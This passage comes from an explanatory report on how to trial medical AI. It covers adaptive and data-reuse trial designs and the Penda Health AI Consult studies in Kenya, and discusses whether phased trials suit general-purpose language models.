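The team would include a clinician, a data scientist, a statistician, a regulatory expert and a patient representative. Few small hospitals could staff such a team for every tool they use. Fosset and colleagues allow hospitals to skip trials of low-risk tools that have been tested elsewhere, as long as the hospitals keep monitoring them, which would make the workload more manageable.

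### Approval for changes that haven't happened yet

Device law was written for products that rarely change. If a company had to apply to the FDA again for every adjustment, it might leave a known fault in place to avoid the paperwork. The FDA therefore lets companies submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future updates and how the company will check them. If the agency accepts the plan, the company can make those updates without a full new application.

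A plan for the sepsis alert might let the company recalibrate the risk estimates each year if the new version performs at least as well as the old one on recent patients. Adding a new type of model or offering the alert for children would fall outside the plan. Fosset and colleagues recommend that trial teams use similar plans to set out what may change, how they will test each update and when they will return to an earlier version.

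These plans work well for small, foreseeable changes. They are less useful for deciding whether patients still benefit, since a company can often verify an update by measuring its accuracy on stored records. Chakraborty points out that current guidance doesn't specify how companies should measure safety and effectiveness over time. A plan also applies only to products the FDA regulates, which excludes much of the decision support software described earlier.

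### Trials designed for change

An adaptive trial lets investigators change some features partway through, according to rules they set beforehand. They might stop early, recruit more patients or assign more people to the treatment that seems to be working. A platform trial extends this by testing several treatments under one protocol, so investigators can add or drop treatments without starting a new trial. Fosset and colleagues suggest treating each version of an AI model as a separate treatment in such a trial. When version 2 of the sepsis alert is ready, investigators could randomize patients between version 1, version 2 and usual care, and later drop version 1.

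This is attractive because every version has a concurrent comparison group, but it only works if each version lasts long enough to recruit patients. *Clinical Trial Design and Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* also describes trials that retrain an algorithm partway through, and warns that an unvalidated update could put patients at risk. A short silent run before each new version would reduce that risk.

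In a stepped-wedge trial, all sites start without the software and switch to it one after another in random order. For example, five hospitals might begin with usual care, with one switching every three months. If deaths are falling everywhere for some other reason, they will also fall at the hospitals still waiting to switch. The design suits hospitals that want the software eventually but can't all install it at once. In one such trial described by Fosset and colleagues, doctors received predictions of which cancer patients were likely to die, along with prompts to act on them. The doctors had more conversations with high-risk patients about the goals of their care, but the trial can't show how much of the increase was due to the prompts.

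Software updates during the trial are a problem for this design. If the company replaces the software after the third hospital has switched, only two hospitals remain to compare with the new version, and that number falls to zero as they switch too. The version that hospitals will go on using would therefore have the weakest evidence.

*Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* (Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu, 2025) proposes an approach called dynamic deployment, in which a hospital would keep adjusting a system after its release while continuously measuring the results. The adjustments would respond to patients' outcomes, experts' reviews and users' comments. The paper is mainly about large language models, which people can update with new data, connect to new tools or steer with different instructions.

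They also define the system broadly, to include the users, the screen design and the method of updating as well as the model. The hospital could respond to a problem by retraining staff or changing the screen, without changing the model. A trial could compare this whole arrangement with usual care. The investigators would then be testing a way of managing AI, which can stay the same even when the model changes.

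Rosenthal and colleagues argue that a team doesn't need to work out how much each part of a system contributes, as long as it measures results that matter. This is reasonable for deciding whether to keep the system, but less so for deciding how to improve it. In the TRICORDER trial, for example, a team that saw only the number of diagnoses might have retrained the algorithms when the main problem was that doctors weren't using the stethoscope.

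Some researchers cite drug trials as a precedent for testing systems that keep changing, because investigators in some early trials use each patient's response to choose the next patient's dose. They see this as an answer to the CONSORT-AI group, which had left learning systems out of its guideline because it considered them too new. But the drug in those trials stays the same and only the dose changes, whereas a learning system can itself change from one patient to the next.

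Rosenthal and colleagues accept that dynamic deployment isn't suitable for everything. They expect little benefit for predictable tasks such as reading images, and think the risks may be too great for surgical robots or software that acts without supervision. Hospitals also can't retrain many of the leading language models, because the companies that own them don't allow it. But many doctors already use such tools with no monitoring. Rosenthal and colleagues cite a survey of 1,000 British doctors in which 20% said they used generative AI in their work. A system that measures its own results would be an improvement on unmonitored use, even without a control group.

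### Reusing an old trial for a new model

Another way to keep up with new versions is to make each trial smaller. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called BRIDGE for software that sorts patients into high and low risk. The design relies on the fact that such software affects patients only through the care it leads to. If an old model and a new one both label a woman high-risk, and she would get the same scan either way, it makes no difference to her which model was used. Investigators can therefore run the new model on the stored records of an old trial, reuse the results of patients whom both models flag, and recruit new patients mainly from those whom only the new model flags.

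If *c* is the share of the new model's high-risk patients whom the old model also flagged, the benefit of acting on the new model is

*c* × (benefit among patients both models flag) + (1 − *c*) × (benefit among patients only the new one flags)

The old trial supplies the first benefit and the new trial supplies the second. Four conditions have to hold for this to be valid:

- The patients are similar in both trials, including how common the disease is and how well they respond to treatment.
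- Both trials define and measure outcomes in the same way.
- A high-risk label leads to the same care.
- Staff follow the software's recommendations in both trials, and the shared data come from comparable equipment.

As an example, Nercessian and colleagues simulated a trial using Mirai, a model that predicts breast cancer risk from mammograms. The trial offered extra MRI scans to some of the women Mirai placed in the top 5% for risk, to see whether fewer would have advanced cancer within three years. They assumed that 2% of these women would have it without the extra scans, and that the scans would prevent 30% of those cases. They also assumed that investigators had already completed a similar trial with an older model from the same team. On 130,712 real mammograms from San Francisco, the older model had flagged 46.6% of the cases that Mirai flagged.

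| Group | Women needed | Reused from the old trial | Newly recruited |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRI | 4,079 | 1,901 | 2,178 |
| Usual screening | 16,313 | 7,602 | 8,711 |
| Total | 20,392 | 9,503 | 10,889 |

At $1,500 per scan, avoiding 1,901 MRI scans would save about $2.85 million.

The design may not save much time, although Nercessian and colleagues present it as a way to speed up trials. Mirai flags one woman in 20, so a conventional trial would have to screen about 408,000 women to find the 20,392 it needs. This design needs only 10,889, but they must be women whom only Mirai flags, about one in 37, so it would also have to screen about 408,000. If the number of eligible women limits recruitment, recruitment would take just as long, and each new participant would still need three years of follow-up. The design would be faster only if something else, such as the number of MRI appointments,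 was limiting the trial.

The saving also depends on how similar the models are. Another early model from the same team predicted breast density instead of cancer, and its high-risk group overlapped with Mirai's by only 2.5%. Reusing a trial of that model would have reduced enrollment by about 510 of 20,392 women. Two sepsis models that differed only in whether they included data such as age and weight overlapped by 64.8%.

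A large overlap does not help if the other conditions fail. Suppose the old trial found that MRI prevented eight advanced cancers per 1,000 women flagged by both models, and the new trial finds that it prevents four per 1,000 women flagged only by the new model. The combined benefit is 0.466 × 8 + 0.534 × 4, or about 5.9 per 1,000. But suppose more high-risk women have since started taking tamoxifen, a drug that lowers the risk of breast cancer, and MRI would now prevent only five advanced cancers per 1,000 women flagged by both models. The true benefit is then about 4.5 per 1,000, and the reused data have exaggerated it by nearly a third. Nercessian and colleagues raise the tamoxifen problem and recommend detailed records of such changes.

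The condition about following recommendations is hard to meet for alerts. In the invented ward study, nurses acted on more of the alerts after the message changed. Sepsis software could flag the same patients in two trials and still lead to different care. BRIDGE suits breast screening better, where the label leads to a defined offer of a scan.

### The case for keeping the software the same

Defenders of fixed trials can reply that this flexibility makes the result harder to interpret. Chakraborty makes the same point about learning systems, for which a single p-value, the usual test of whether a result could be due to chance, no longer refers to one effect. He concludes that researchers should monitor risks over time as well as run trials. It would be equally reasonable to conclude that investigators should not change the software during a trial.

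Reporting each version separately would solve the problem of interpretation but make the trial much larger. Investigators testing four versions of the lung clot software would need about 9,000 patients per version. Fosset and colleagues describe a statistical alternative, the parametric g-formula, which uses a model of patients' progress to estimate what would have happened if version 1 had stayed in use throughout. They caution against using it when that model is badly specified, but readers of a trial may be unable to tell whether it is.

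A fixed trial can still allow urgent safety corrections, and developers can make other changes beforehand, during the early live study. The main objection is that hospitals may use a different version from the one tested. BRIDGE's data suggest that this is a real problem. Mirai and its predecessor came from the same team and predicted the same disease, yet more than half of the cases in Mirai's high-risk group were not in the older model's. Even a good trial of the older model would provide little evidence about those women. However, a recalibrated model that kept patients in the same order would flag the same people if the hospital adjusted the threshold to match.

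Before deciding how much new evidence they need, hospitals could measure how many of the same patients the old and new versions flag. They can keep one version in use throughout the trial and run each new version silently on the same patients, much as Wong and colleagues ran Epic's old model behind the new one. The trial's result probably still applies if both versions flag nearly the same patients and staff see the same message. If the versions disagree about half of the patients, the hospital needs a new trial, which can enrol the patients on whom they disagree.

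## What happened when a general-purpose language model went through the stages?

Most of the trials described so far tested software built for one job, such as finding adenomas. AI Consult checks the work of clinicians who treat everything from coughs to high blood pressure, and it runs on GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI. Penda Health, a network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, developed AI Consult with the company that supplies its electronic records. They gave GPT-4o written instructions without retraining it. The instructions describe Penda's clinics, summarize Kenyan treatment guidelines and include examples of serious and minor mistakes.

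Penda's patients usually see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and often has no doctor to consult. When the officer finishes part of the record, such as the diagnosis, the software sends the notes to GPT-4o and shows a colour. Green means no concerns, and yellow means there is advice the officer can choose to open. Red brings up a warning that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, though the officer still makes every decision.

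### The stages overlapped

Researchers have tested language models on written cases from Kenya, reviewed AI Consult's safety, studied its use in practice and run a randomized trial, though not in that order.

| Test | What it covered | Data from | Results published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penda's own audit | 100 uses of version 1 | Early 2024 | July 2025 |
| Safety review | 1,469 records, version 1 | July to September 2024 | March 2026 |
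| Quality-improvement study | 39,849 visits, version 2 | 30 January to 18 April 2025 | July 2025 |
| Randomized trial | 9,691 patients, version 2 | 22 April to 16 July 2025 | June 2026 |
| Written cases | 507 cases, other models | Not stated | October 2025 |

Tests on written cases would normally come first. *Benchmarking Large Language Models and Clinicians Using Locally Generated Primary Healthcare Vignettes* compared five models with Kenyan clinicians. Physicians scored each answer from 1 to 5 without knowing its source. For agreement with guidelines, the clinicians averaged 2.86 and the models between 4.25 and 4.72. But GPT-4o was not one of the five models, and the results came out three months after the trial had stopped enrolling patients. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (2026), which came out even later, tested models in Rwanda on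 health workers' questions. GPT-4o was among the models that outscored local clinicians.

PATH (2025), the global health organization that sponsored the trial, announced it on 11 March 2025 and called it "Phase 3". Penda was then less than six weeks into the live study that would normally come before such a trial. The trial began four days after that study ended and three months before the study's results were published.

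### A reassuring audit and a less reassuring review

In the first version of AI Consult, launched in February 2024, clinicians had to click a button to get advice. Penda's quality team checked 100 randomly chosen uses and scored the advice from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that 64 scored 5, 21 scored 4 and 14 scored 3, and that the team couldn't assess the remaining one. The audit helped give Penda's leaders the confidence to go further.

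*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger review by trained physicians, from a period when Penda was still using the first version. The advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of the 1,469 records. Hallucinations, or invented details, appeared in 3.4% and mostly involved abbreviations or drug names. But advice that followed the guidelines overall could still include a dangerous item, and the physicians judged a recommendation actively harmful in 115 records (7.8%).

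Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two reviews. If 7.8% of the advice was harmful, the probability of finding none in 100 cases is 0.922<sup>100</sup>, or about 3 in 10,000. Penda's team was judging its own product and may have been more lenient, or the tool and the way clinicians used it may have changed between the reviews.

Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of visits, so they ignored a lot of the advice, but 67 of the harmful recommendations still ended up in the final notes. The physicians also found 118 visits in which the clinician's first notes contained a risk and the final notes did not. More patients may have been helped than harmed, but these counts don't reflect how serious each case was.

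### Fewer mistakes in the notes

Clinicians had used the first version in only about 60% of visits, so Penda made the second version run automatically. Penda gave this version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics, and the software ran silently for the others. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, but the two groups in their table add up to 39,579.

The first month served as an early live evaluation, unusually large at about 16,000 visits. Penda's staff watched clinicians at work and found that the advice was arriving too slowly because the software was sending so many requests at once. Engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds. Clinicians were also leaving many red warnings unresolved, so Penda coached them, showed them how they compared with their colleagues, and praised those who used the tool well. The share of visits ending with an unresolved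 red warning fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool, but stayed at about 40% in the other group, where nobody could see the warnings.

A panel of 108 physicians then rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI Consult. These are the results after the first month.

| Type of mistake | Reduction with AI Consult | Uncertainty range | Visits needed to avoid one mistake |
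|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 31.8% | 21.9% to 40.5% | 11.3 |
| Choosing tests | 10.3% | 1.0% to 18.8% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 6.9% to 24.2% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 6.8% to 18.3% | 13.9 |

The last column also shows how common mistakes were. Avoiding one treatment mistake every 13.9 visits is a fall of 7.2 percentage points. If that is a 12.7% reduction, the physicians must have found treatment mistakes in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. Either care at these clinics was often poor or the physicians had very high standards. They also disagreed a good deal about whether a visit contained a mistake. Agreement between two physicians rating the same visit was between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

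The bigger problem is that the physicians saw only the notes. AI Consult prompts clinicians to fill gaps in the record, and by the end of the study their notes were typically 600 characters long, against 490 in the other group. A clinician who asks every patient about allergies but writes down the answer only when prompted will appear to take a better history with the tool. This could explain why history-taking improved most, but it explains the fall in wrong diagnoses and unsuitable drugs less convincingly.

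Korom and colleagues also had two OpenAI models rate the notes, and their ratings showed an even larger fall in treatment mistakes, of 19% and 22%. The researchers acknowledge that notes written to score well with one language model may also score well with another. OpenAI funded the study, seven of its staff co-wrote the paper, and it selected the physicians on the panel. Blinding the panel limited bias, but the physicians could still see which notes were longer.

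There was little sign of a difference for patients. Eight days after their visit, 3.8% of those treated with the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those treated without it. The difference could easily be due to chance, and Penda had answers for only about 38% of visits.

Two patients whose cases reached Penda's safety reporting system had died, and the software had raised red warnings about both. One was a young adult with chest pain, whose clinician was in the group that couldn't see the warnings. The other was an infant with low oxygen, whose clinician had the tool, but in the first month red warnings did not always appear on the screen. Korom and colleagues found no case in which the advice itself had caused harm.

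### The randomized trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the trial on 26 June 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomized 103 clinical officers, 52 to use AI Consult and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients at all 16 clinics. They analysed 9,347 patients after losing touch with some and excluding those who had seen more than one officer.

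The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency or hospital care, and harm from, for example, a missed diagnosis or an unsuitable prescription. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and Kenyan family physicians judged the reported events without knowing which group the patient was in. PATH's *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025), a protocol summary from before enrolment began, gives much the same aim, so there is no sign that the investigators switched outcomes.

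| Result | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) |
| Death or hospital admission | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |
| Correct antibiotic decision for fever | 61 of 145 (42%) | 79 of 170 (46%) |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 132 of 2,799 (4.7%) | 153 of 2,783 (5.5%) |
| Malnutrition diagnosed, children under five | 49 of 130 (38%) | 43 of 120 (36%) |

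None of these differences was statistically significant. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77, with an uncertainty range of 0.55 to 1.08.

The notes did improve again. When the family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, the odds that they approved of the diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with AI Consult, and the odds that they approved of the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. But the same trial found no improvement in the specific decisions it counted, such as antibiotics for fever. The numbers of patients were often small, so a real improvement could have gone undetected. Better record-keeping could also account for part of the higher ratings.

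The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red warnings. They rated 91.8% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 4.0% neutral and 4.2% somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians considered the clinician's choice justified in only 28.4%. This suggests that clinicians often received good advice and didn't act on all of it. The review couldn't detect cases in which the software showed green but missed a dangerous problem.

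No death or hospital admission in the trial appeared to result from the tool. Agweyu and colleagues call it safe but add that the trial was too small to detect rare harms. Using GPT-4o cost 4 cents per patient, excluding the cost of building and maintaining the system. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower per patient, but the investigators had not planned that comparison in advance.

OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical help to develop AI Consult but had no role in the trial. Two of the trial's authors held stock options in Penda. The Gates Foundation paid for the research.

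The result is harder to interpret because the paper identifies the model as the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, but enrolment began in April. Either the model changed during the trial or the date is wrong. The paper followed CONSORT-AI, and Xiaoxuan Liu, who led the writing of that guideline, was a co-author. Even so, the clarity that its item on versions is meant to provide is missing, which shows how easily that item can go wrong.

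The earlier live study may also have affected the comparison group. During those 11 weeks, clinicians with AI Consult seemed to learn from it. The share of their visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45% to 35%, while the other group's share hardly changed. The trial then randomized clinicians again, so roughly half of the clinicians now without the tool had probably just used it for 11 weeks. If they kept their new habits, the trial would have underestimated the benefit. Agweyu and colleagues mention that clinicians may have shared ideas during the trial, which would have the same effect, but they do not list earlier use of the tool as a limitation.

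### Why the raw rate and the adjusted ratio disagree

Two news reports about the same trial patients could easily have confused readers. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gave treatment failure rates of 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without it. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported a 23% decrease that was not statistically significant.

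The likely explanation is that the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the comparison group, while the Pipeline clinic had 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, perhaps because their patients are sicker, comparing the totals partly compares the clinics. This can reverse a result, as an invented example with two clinics shows.

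| Clinic | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| A, with sicker patients | 75 of 2,500 (3.0%) | 60 of 1,500 (4.0%) |
| B, with healthier patients | 12 of 1,500 (0.8%) | 25 of 2,500 (1.0%) |
| Both | 87 of 4,000 (2.2%) | 85 of 4,000 (2.1%) |

The AI group does better at each clinic but slightly worse overall, because more of its patients went to clinic A. An adjusted analysis compares patients within each clinic and then combines the results. Here it would give an odds ratio of about 0.75.

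In the real trial, the estimates favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics, which fits this explanation. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because each clinic had few failures and the statistical model pulls the clinics' estimates towards their average. The analysis also adjusted for differences between individual clinicians, which may account for some of the change.

The adjusted ratio is the fairer comparison, but it doesn't show that the tool worked, because the range runs from a 45% fall in the odds of treatment failure to an 8% rise. Penda had assigned clinicians within each clinic for its earlier study, and doing the same in the trial would have made such a large imbalance less likely.

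### How many patients would it take?

The investigators planned the trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. Few medical interventions halve a bad outcome. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>2</sub>, each group needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)]/(*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

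This is a slightly more exact version of the formula used for the lung clot trial. The last column below multiplies the result by 1.5, as the investigators did, to allow for similarities between patients of the same clinician.

| Fall to be detected | Patients per group | With clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure, 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 | 3,500 |
| Treatment failure, 2.0% to 1.5% | 10,800 | 16,200 |
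| Death or hospital admission, 0.4% to 0.3% | 55,000 | 82,000 |

An odds ratio of 0.77 corresponds to a fall from 2.0% to about 1.5%. If that is the true effect, a trial of this size had about a one-in-three chance of detecting it. The planners fixed the trial's size before the earlier live study was complete. With its results, they could have expected a smaller effect, since it found 13% fewer treatment mistakes and 12% fewer patients who weren't feeling better, both well short of a 50% reduction.

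Bilal Mateen of PATH, one of the trial's authors, told NPR that about 139,000 people would be needed to detect a meaningful difference. Enrolling that many at the trial's pace would take more than three years. The investigators considered extending the trial to look for a reduction in serious events but decided against it. Penda's earlier study covered visits about four times as fast by relying on routine records, but it lacked outcomes for most patients.

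### Which outcome suits a tool that does everything?

Agweyu and colleagues describe the choice of main outcome as an open question. A trial of software that detects heart attacks can measure how quickly patients get treatment. But AI Consult might catch a drug interaction in one patient and a missed pregnancy test in the next, so a measure tied to one disease captures very little of what it does. Only 59 patients in the trial received a malaria drug. Deaths and hospital admissions cover every disease but are too rare to serve as the main outcome.

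Treatment failure was an imperfect compromise. Alastair Denniston, another co-author of the trial, pointed out in the university's announcement that many primary care patients would recover whatever the clinician did. Fourteen days is also a short follow-up period. A clinical officer told NPR about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart, she heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. If she had sent him home, his cold might have cleared up within two weeks, and the trial would have counted his visit as a success.

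Patients' opinions are hard to use as a substitute. Satisfaction was identical in the two groups. In the earlier study, Korom and colleagues found that patients were less likely to seek care elsewhere after receiving unsuitable medicines (7.9%) than after receiving only suitable ones (12.3%). Some patients probably wanted an antibiotic and were content once they had it. A tool that reduced unnecessary prescriptions could therefore do worse on this measure.

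That leaves ratings of the notes, which are sensitive enough to show an effect in a trial of practical size, but the rater never meets the patient. A study in Nigeria tested how much that matters.

### A second doctor in the next room

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) studied 21 community health workers at two clinics in the city of Kano. Each worker saw a patient, wrote a care plan, received a language model's comments and revised the plan. A physician then examined the patient independently and provided treatment. Later, the physician compared the worker's two plans without knowing which was which. The researchers also offered tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary infections to patients with relevant symptoms. As in a silent evaluation, no patient's treatment depended on the model, but the researchers could still observe how the health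 workers responded to its advice.

The health workers liked the advice and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic physicians who later read a sample of the notes preferred the revised plans, much as the reviewers at Penda had preferred notes written with AI Consult. But the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. The workers also dropped some malaria tests that would have been negative, but added unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections. They did not detect significantly more disease.

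The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient. Its suggestions on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move a plan away from the physician's as towards it. The workers followed about a third of all the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the helpful ones. Such poor selection is a serious problem for any tool whose safety depends on a person rejecting bad advice.

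Despite these results, the better notes at Penda may still reflect better care. The Nigerian workers had less clinical training than Kenyan clinical officers and said they would normally have referred 77% of these patients to a physician. The physicians may also have learned things that the patients had not told the health workers. When the researchers gave the model the symptoms that the physicians had recorded, its advice improved but closed only a small part of the gap. Only 491 of the study's 660 patients count towards the blinded comparison, because a software error at first showed physicians the plans in a fixed order. Still, the study is the best available test of whether reading notes is a good way to judge care, and its result is discouraging. Future trials could have a second clinician examine a random sample of patients, which would cost far less than following 139,000 people.

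### A chatbot that takes the history itself

AI Consult and the Nigerian tool receive only what a health worker types. AMIE, the Google chatbot tested at a Boston clinic, questions patients directly. Brodeur and colleagues checked the patients' records eight weeks after their appointments and found that AMIE's list of possible diagnoses had included the final one in 90% of cases and ranked it in the top three in 75%. This is encouraging for a chatbot running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model with no extra medical training. The figures may slightly overstate AMIE's accuracy, because the clinicians who made the diagnoses had received its list beforehand.

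Reviewers rated AMIE's treatment plans about as appropriate and safe as the clinicians' plans, but less practical and less cost-effective. A clinician knows which tests the clinic can do that day and what a patient is likely to agree to. Penda had a similar problem and had to adjust AI Consult's instructions so that it would stop recommending tests the clinics didn't offer.

The patients were also easier to interview than many people at a busy clinic would be. They all spoke English as their main language, used a computer instead of a phone, and had one main complaint. Recruitment was slow, so the researchers raised the payment for taking part from $25 to $50. The study shows that AMIE can take a useful history from people like these, but without a comparison group it can't establish whether this improved their care.

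### Why written cases look so much better

Language models have done far better in simulations. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. This is more realistic than reading a finished summary. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), MAI-DxO was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians who had reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

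That is strong evidence of diagnostic skill, but a simulated patient's file already contains the information needed for the diagnosis. At Penda, a clinician has to ask for that information and type it in. Three of the 12 safety reports in the live study involved patients AI Consult couldn't have helped, because the clinician had recorded too little or the patient had left early. Simulated cases also have a correct diagnosis to find, whereas many primary care patients have a minor illness that will pass before anyone identifies it.

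*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on written cases drawn from 100 real requests from generalist doctors to specialists. Experts rated the possible actions in each case. Depending on the model, the advice could have led to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an important test. The review of red warnings at Penda would have missed most errors of that kind. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so even weak advice was usually better than none.

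The researchers then gave cases to 101 American physicians. Those with access to GPT-5.4, a much newer model than GPT-4o, wrote better plans than those without AI, but still scored lower than many AI systems working alone. The physicians with access often left out the model's good suggestions. Penda's clinicians did much the same with red warnings. A stronger model would therefore not automatically improve care proportionately, although it might make fewer of the mistakes that the Nigerian workers failed to notice.

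### Checklists for language models

CONSORT-AI omits some details that determine how a language model behaves, but several newer checklists cover them. TRIPOD-LLM is for studies that develop or evaluate language models, and its items vary with the type of study and task. CHART is for studies of chatbots that give health advice, and covers how researchers prompt them. *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (2026) is broader, with 44 items on the model, its instructions, the randomness of its answers, the data, the evaluation of its output and its use in practice.

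REFINE is a checklist meant to be used alongside CONSORT-AI. A panel of 54 experts, two-thirds of whom worked mainly on AI in radiology, voted on its 39 draft items. Each item needed 75% support, and all of them passed in the first round, so the vote may not have been a very demanding test.

The Penda trial already reported much of what REFINE calls for. Agweyu and colleagues published the full instructions given to GPT-4o and its "temperature", a setting that controls how much its answers vary. They used a low temperature of 0.1, but answers can still vary at that setting, so *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* recommends running each case several times. For AI Consult, that would mean measuring how often the same notes produce a yellow alert on one run and a red warning on the next. Clinicians may notice such changes. In Korom and colleagues' survey,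 one complained that the tool at some point "keeps on changing the approach of management".

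## Which parts of the phase model carry over to general-purpose AI systems?

Penda's trial tested AI Consult, a product that does one job in one network of clinics. It showed nothing about other uses of the underlying model, GPT-4o, such as writing software or helping with homework. Most of the phase model carries over to products like AI Consult, but much less to the general-purpose models they run on.

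Google's health framework, *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, puts testing of the base model and testing of the products built on it in separate phases. Developers first measure what the base model knows and how safely it responds. They then test each product in the way people will use it, with passing scores that reflect its clinical risks. To decide what to test, they write down who the user is, what that person wants and the steps involved. The main danger for someone checking symptoms is that the model won't mention a sign that calls for urgent care, while for a doctor who wants a summary of a hospital stay, it is that the summary will contain errors or omissions. A model could do well at one of these tasks and badly at the other, so a single score would be little use to either person.

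### What a trial takes for granted

A phased trial rests on six assumptions. They hold fairly well for a product with one use and badly for a base model.

| What a trial assumes | AI Consult | GPT-4o in general |
|---|---|---|
| The intervention stays the same | Penda can fix the instructions, and the model too if OpenAI keeps offering that version | OpenAI replaces it, and customers modify it |
| It has a stated use | Checking a clinical officer's notes | Almost anything people ask for |
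| It is for a defined population | Patients at 16 clinics | Anyone with access |
| Investigators can limit exposure | By clinic or by clinician | Only while the company controls access |
| People agree on the outcome | Disputed, but Penda could choose one | No outcome covers every use |
| There is a comparison group | Clinicians without the tool | People who may be using a rival model |

General-purpose models change quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported version 5.1 twelve weeks later, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced version 5.2 ten weeks after that. Penda's patient enrolment alone took twelve weeks, at least as long as either gap between releases.

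Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examine whether drug-style approval would suit the most advanced models, and point out that customers can retrain a model or connect it to other software in ways that alter its risks. This makes it hard to say when a modified model has become a new product that needs its own tests. It also makes evidence harder to combine. Researchers can pool the experiences of 10,000 patients who take the same drug, but if 10,000 companies each adapt a model differently, a failure at one may reveal little about the others.

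Testing every use is impossible. A hundred trials the size of Penda's would need almost a million patients and cover only a hundred uses. The users are just as varied, and they learn to phrase their questions differently as they get used to a model, so a test based on last year's questions may no longer match what they type.

Companies can limit exposure more easily because they usually run their models on computers they control and decide who gets access. They lose that control if they publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, or if someone steals them. Carpenter and Ezell contrast this with a drug that fails in testing, which can sit on a shelf with little risk that anyone will take it and use it for something else. The Toronto kidney model's fault harmed nobody because doctors couldn't see its output, but hiding a dangerous model's output would not protect the model from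 theft.

Choosing an outcome was hard for Penda, which settled on 14-day treatment failure as a compromise. It is harder for a base model, because even the list of possible harms is uncertain. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says his company had this problem with its voluntary safety rules. He says that when it fixed a list of requirements in advance, some that hardly mattered could take up 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks weren't on the list. AI developers could copy a partial solution from drug trials, where investigators record the main outcome and every adverse event, including ones nobody predicted.

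Finally, the comparison group needs to go without both the model being tested and anything similar. Suppose 80% of the doctors who receive a new model use it, while 20% of the comparison group use a similar one on their own phones. The trial would measure only 60% of the model's full effect. Because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, the trial would need 1/0.6<sup>2</sup>, or about 2.8, times as many patients as one that measured the full effect. The 20% matches the survey of British doctors mentioned earlier.

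### Should researchers test only specific uses?

Sarah Montgomery-Taylor and her colleagues at Google argue that older evaluation methods work for software with a single task but not for models with hundreds or thousands. A trial should therefore test a specific product for a specific purpose and group of people. The medical trial record supports their argument, since Penda made a trial of a general model possible by giving the model one narrow task.

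*A Principle-based Framework for the Development and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Winslow, Shreibati and colleagues, 2025) describes a consumer health feature that Google built on its Gemini models to answer Fitbit users' questions about their sleep, activity and heart rate. The team tested the feature's safety and factual accuracy, then offered it to volunteers in the United States between October 2024 and February 2025. More than 13,000 people took part, and their use exposed problems the first tests had missed. The team used what it learned to design an expanded version that could handle more kinds of data, write code for harder calculations and explain why it couldn't answer a question.

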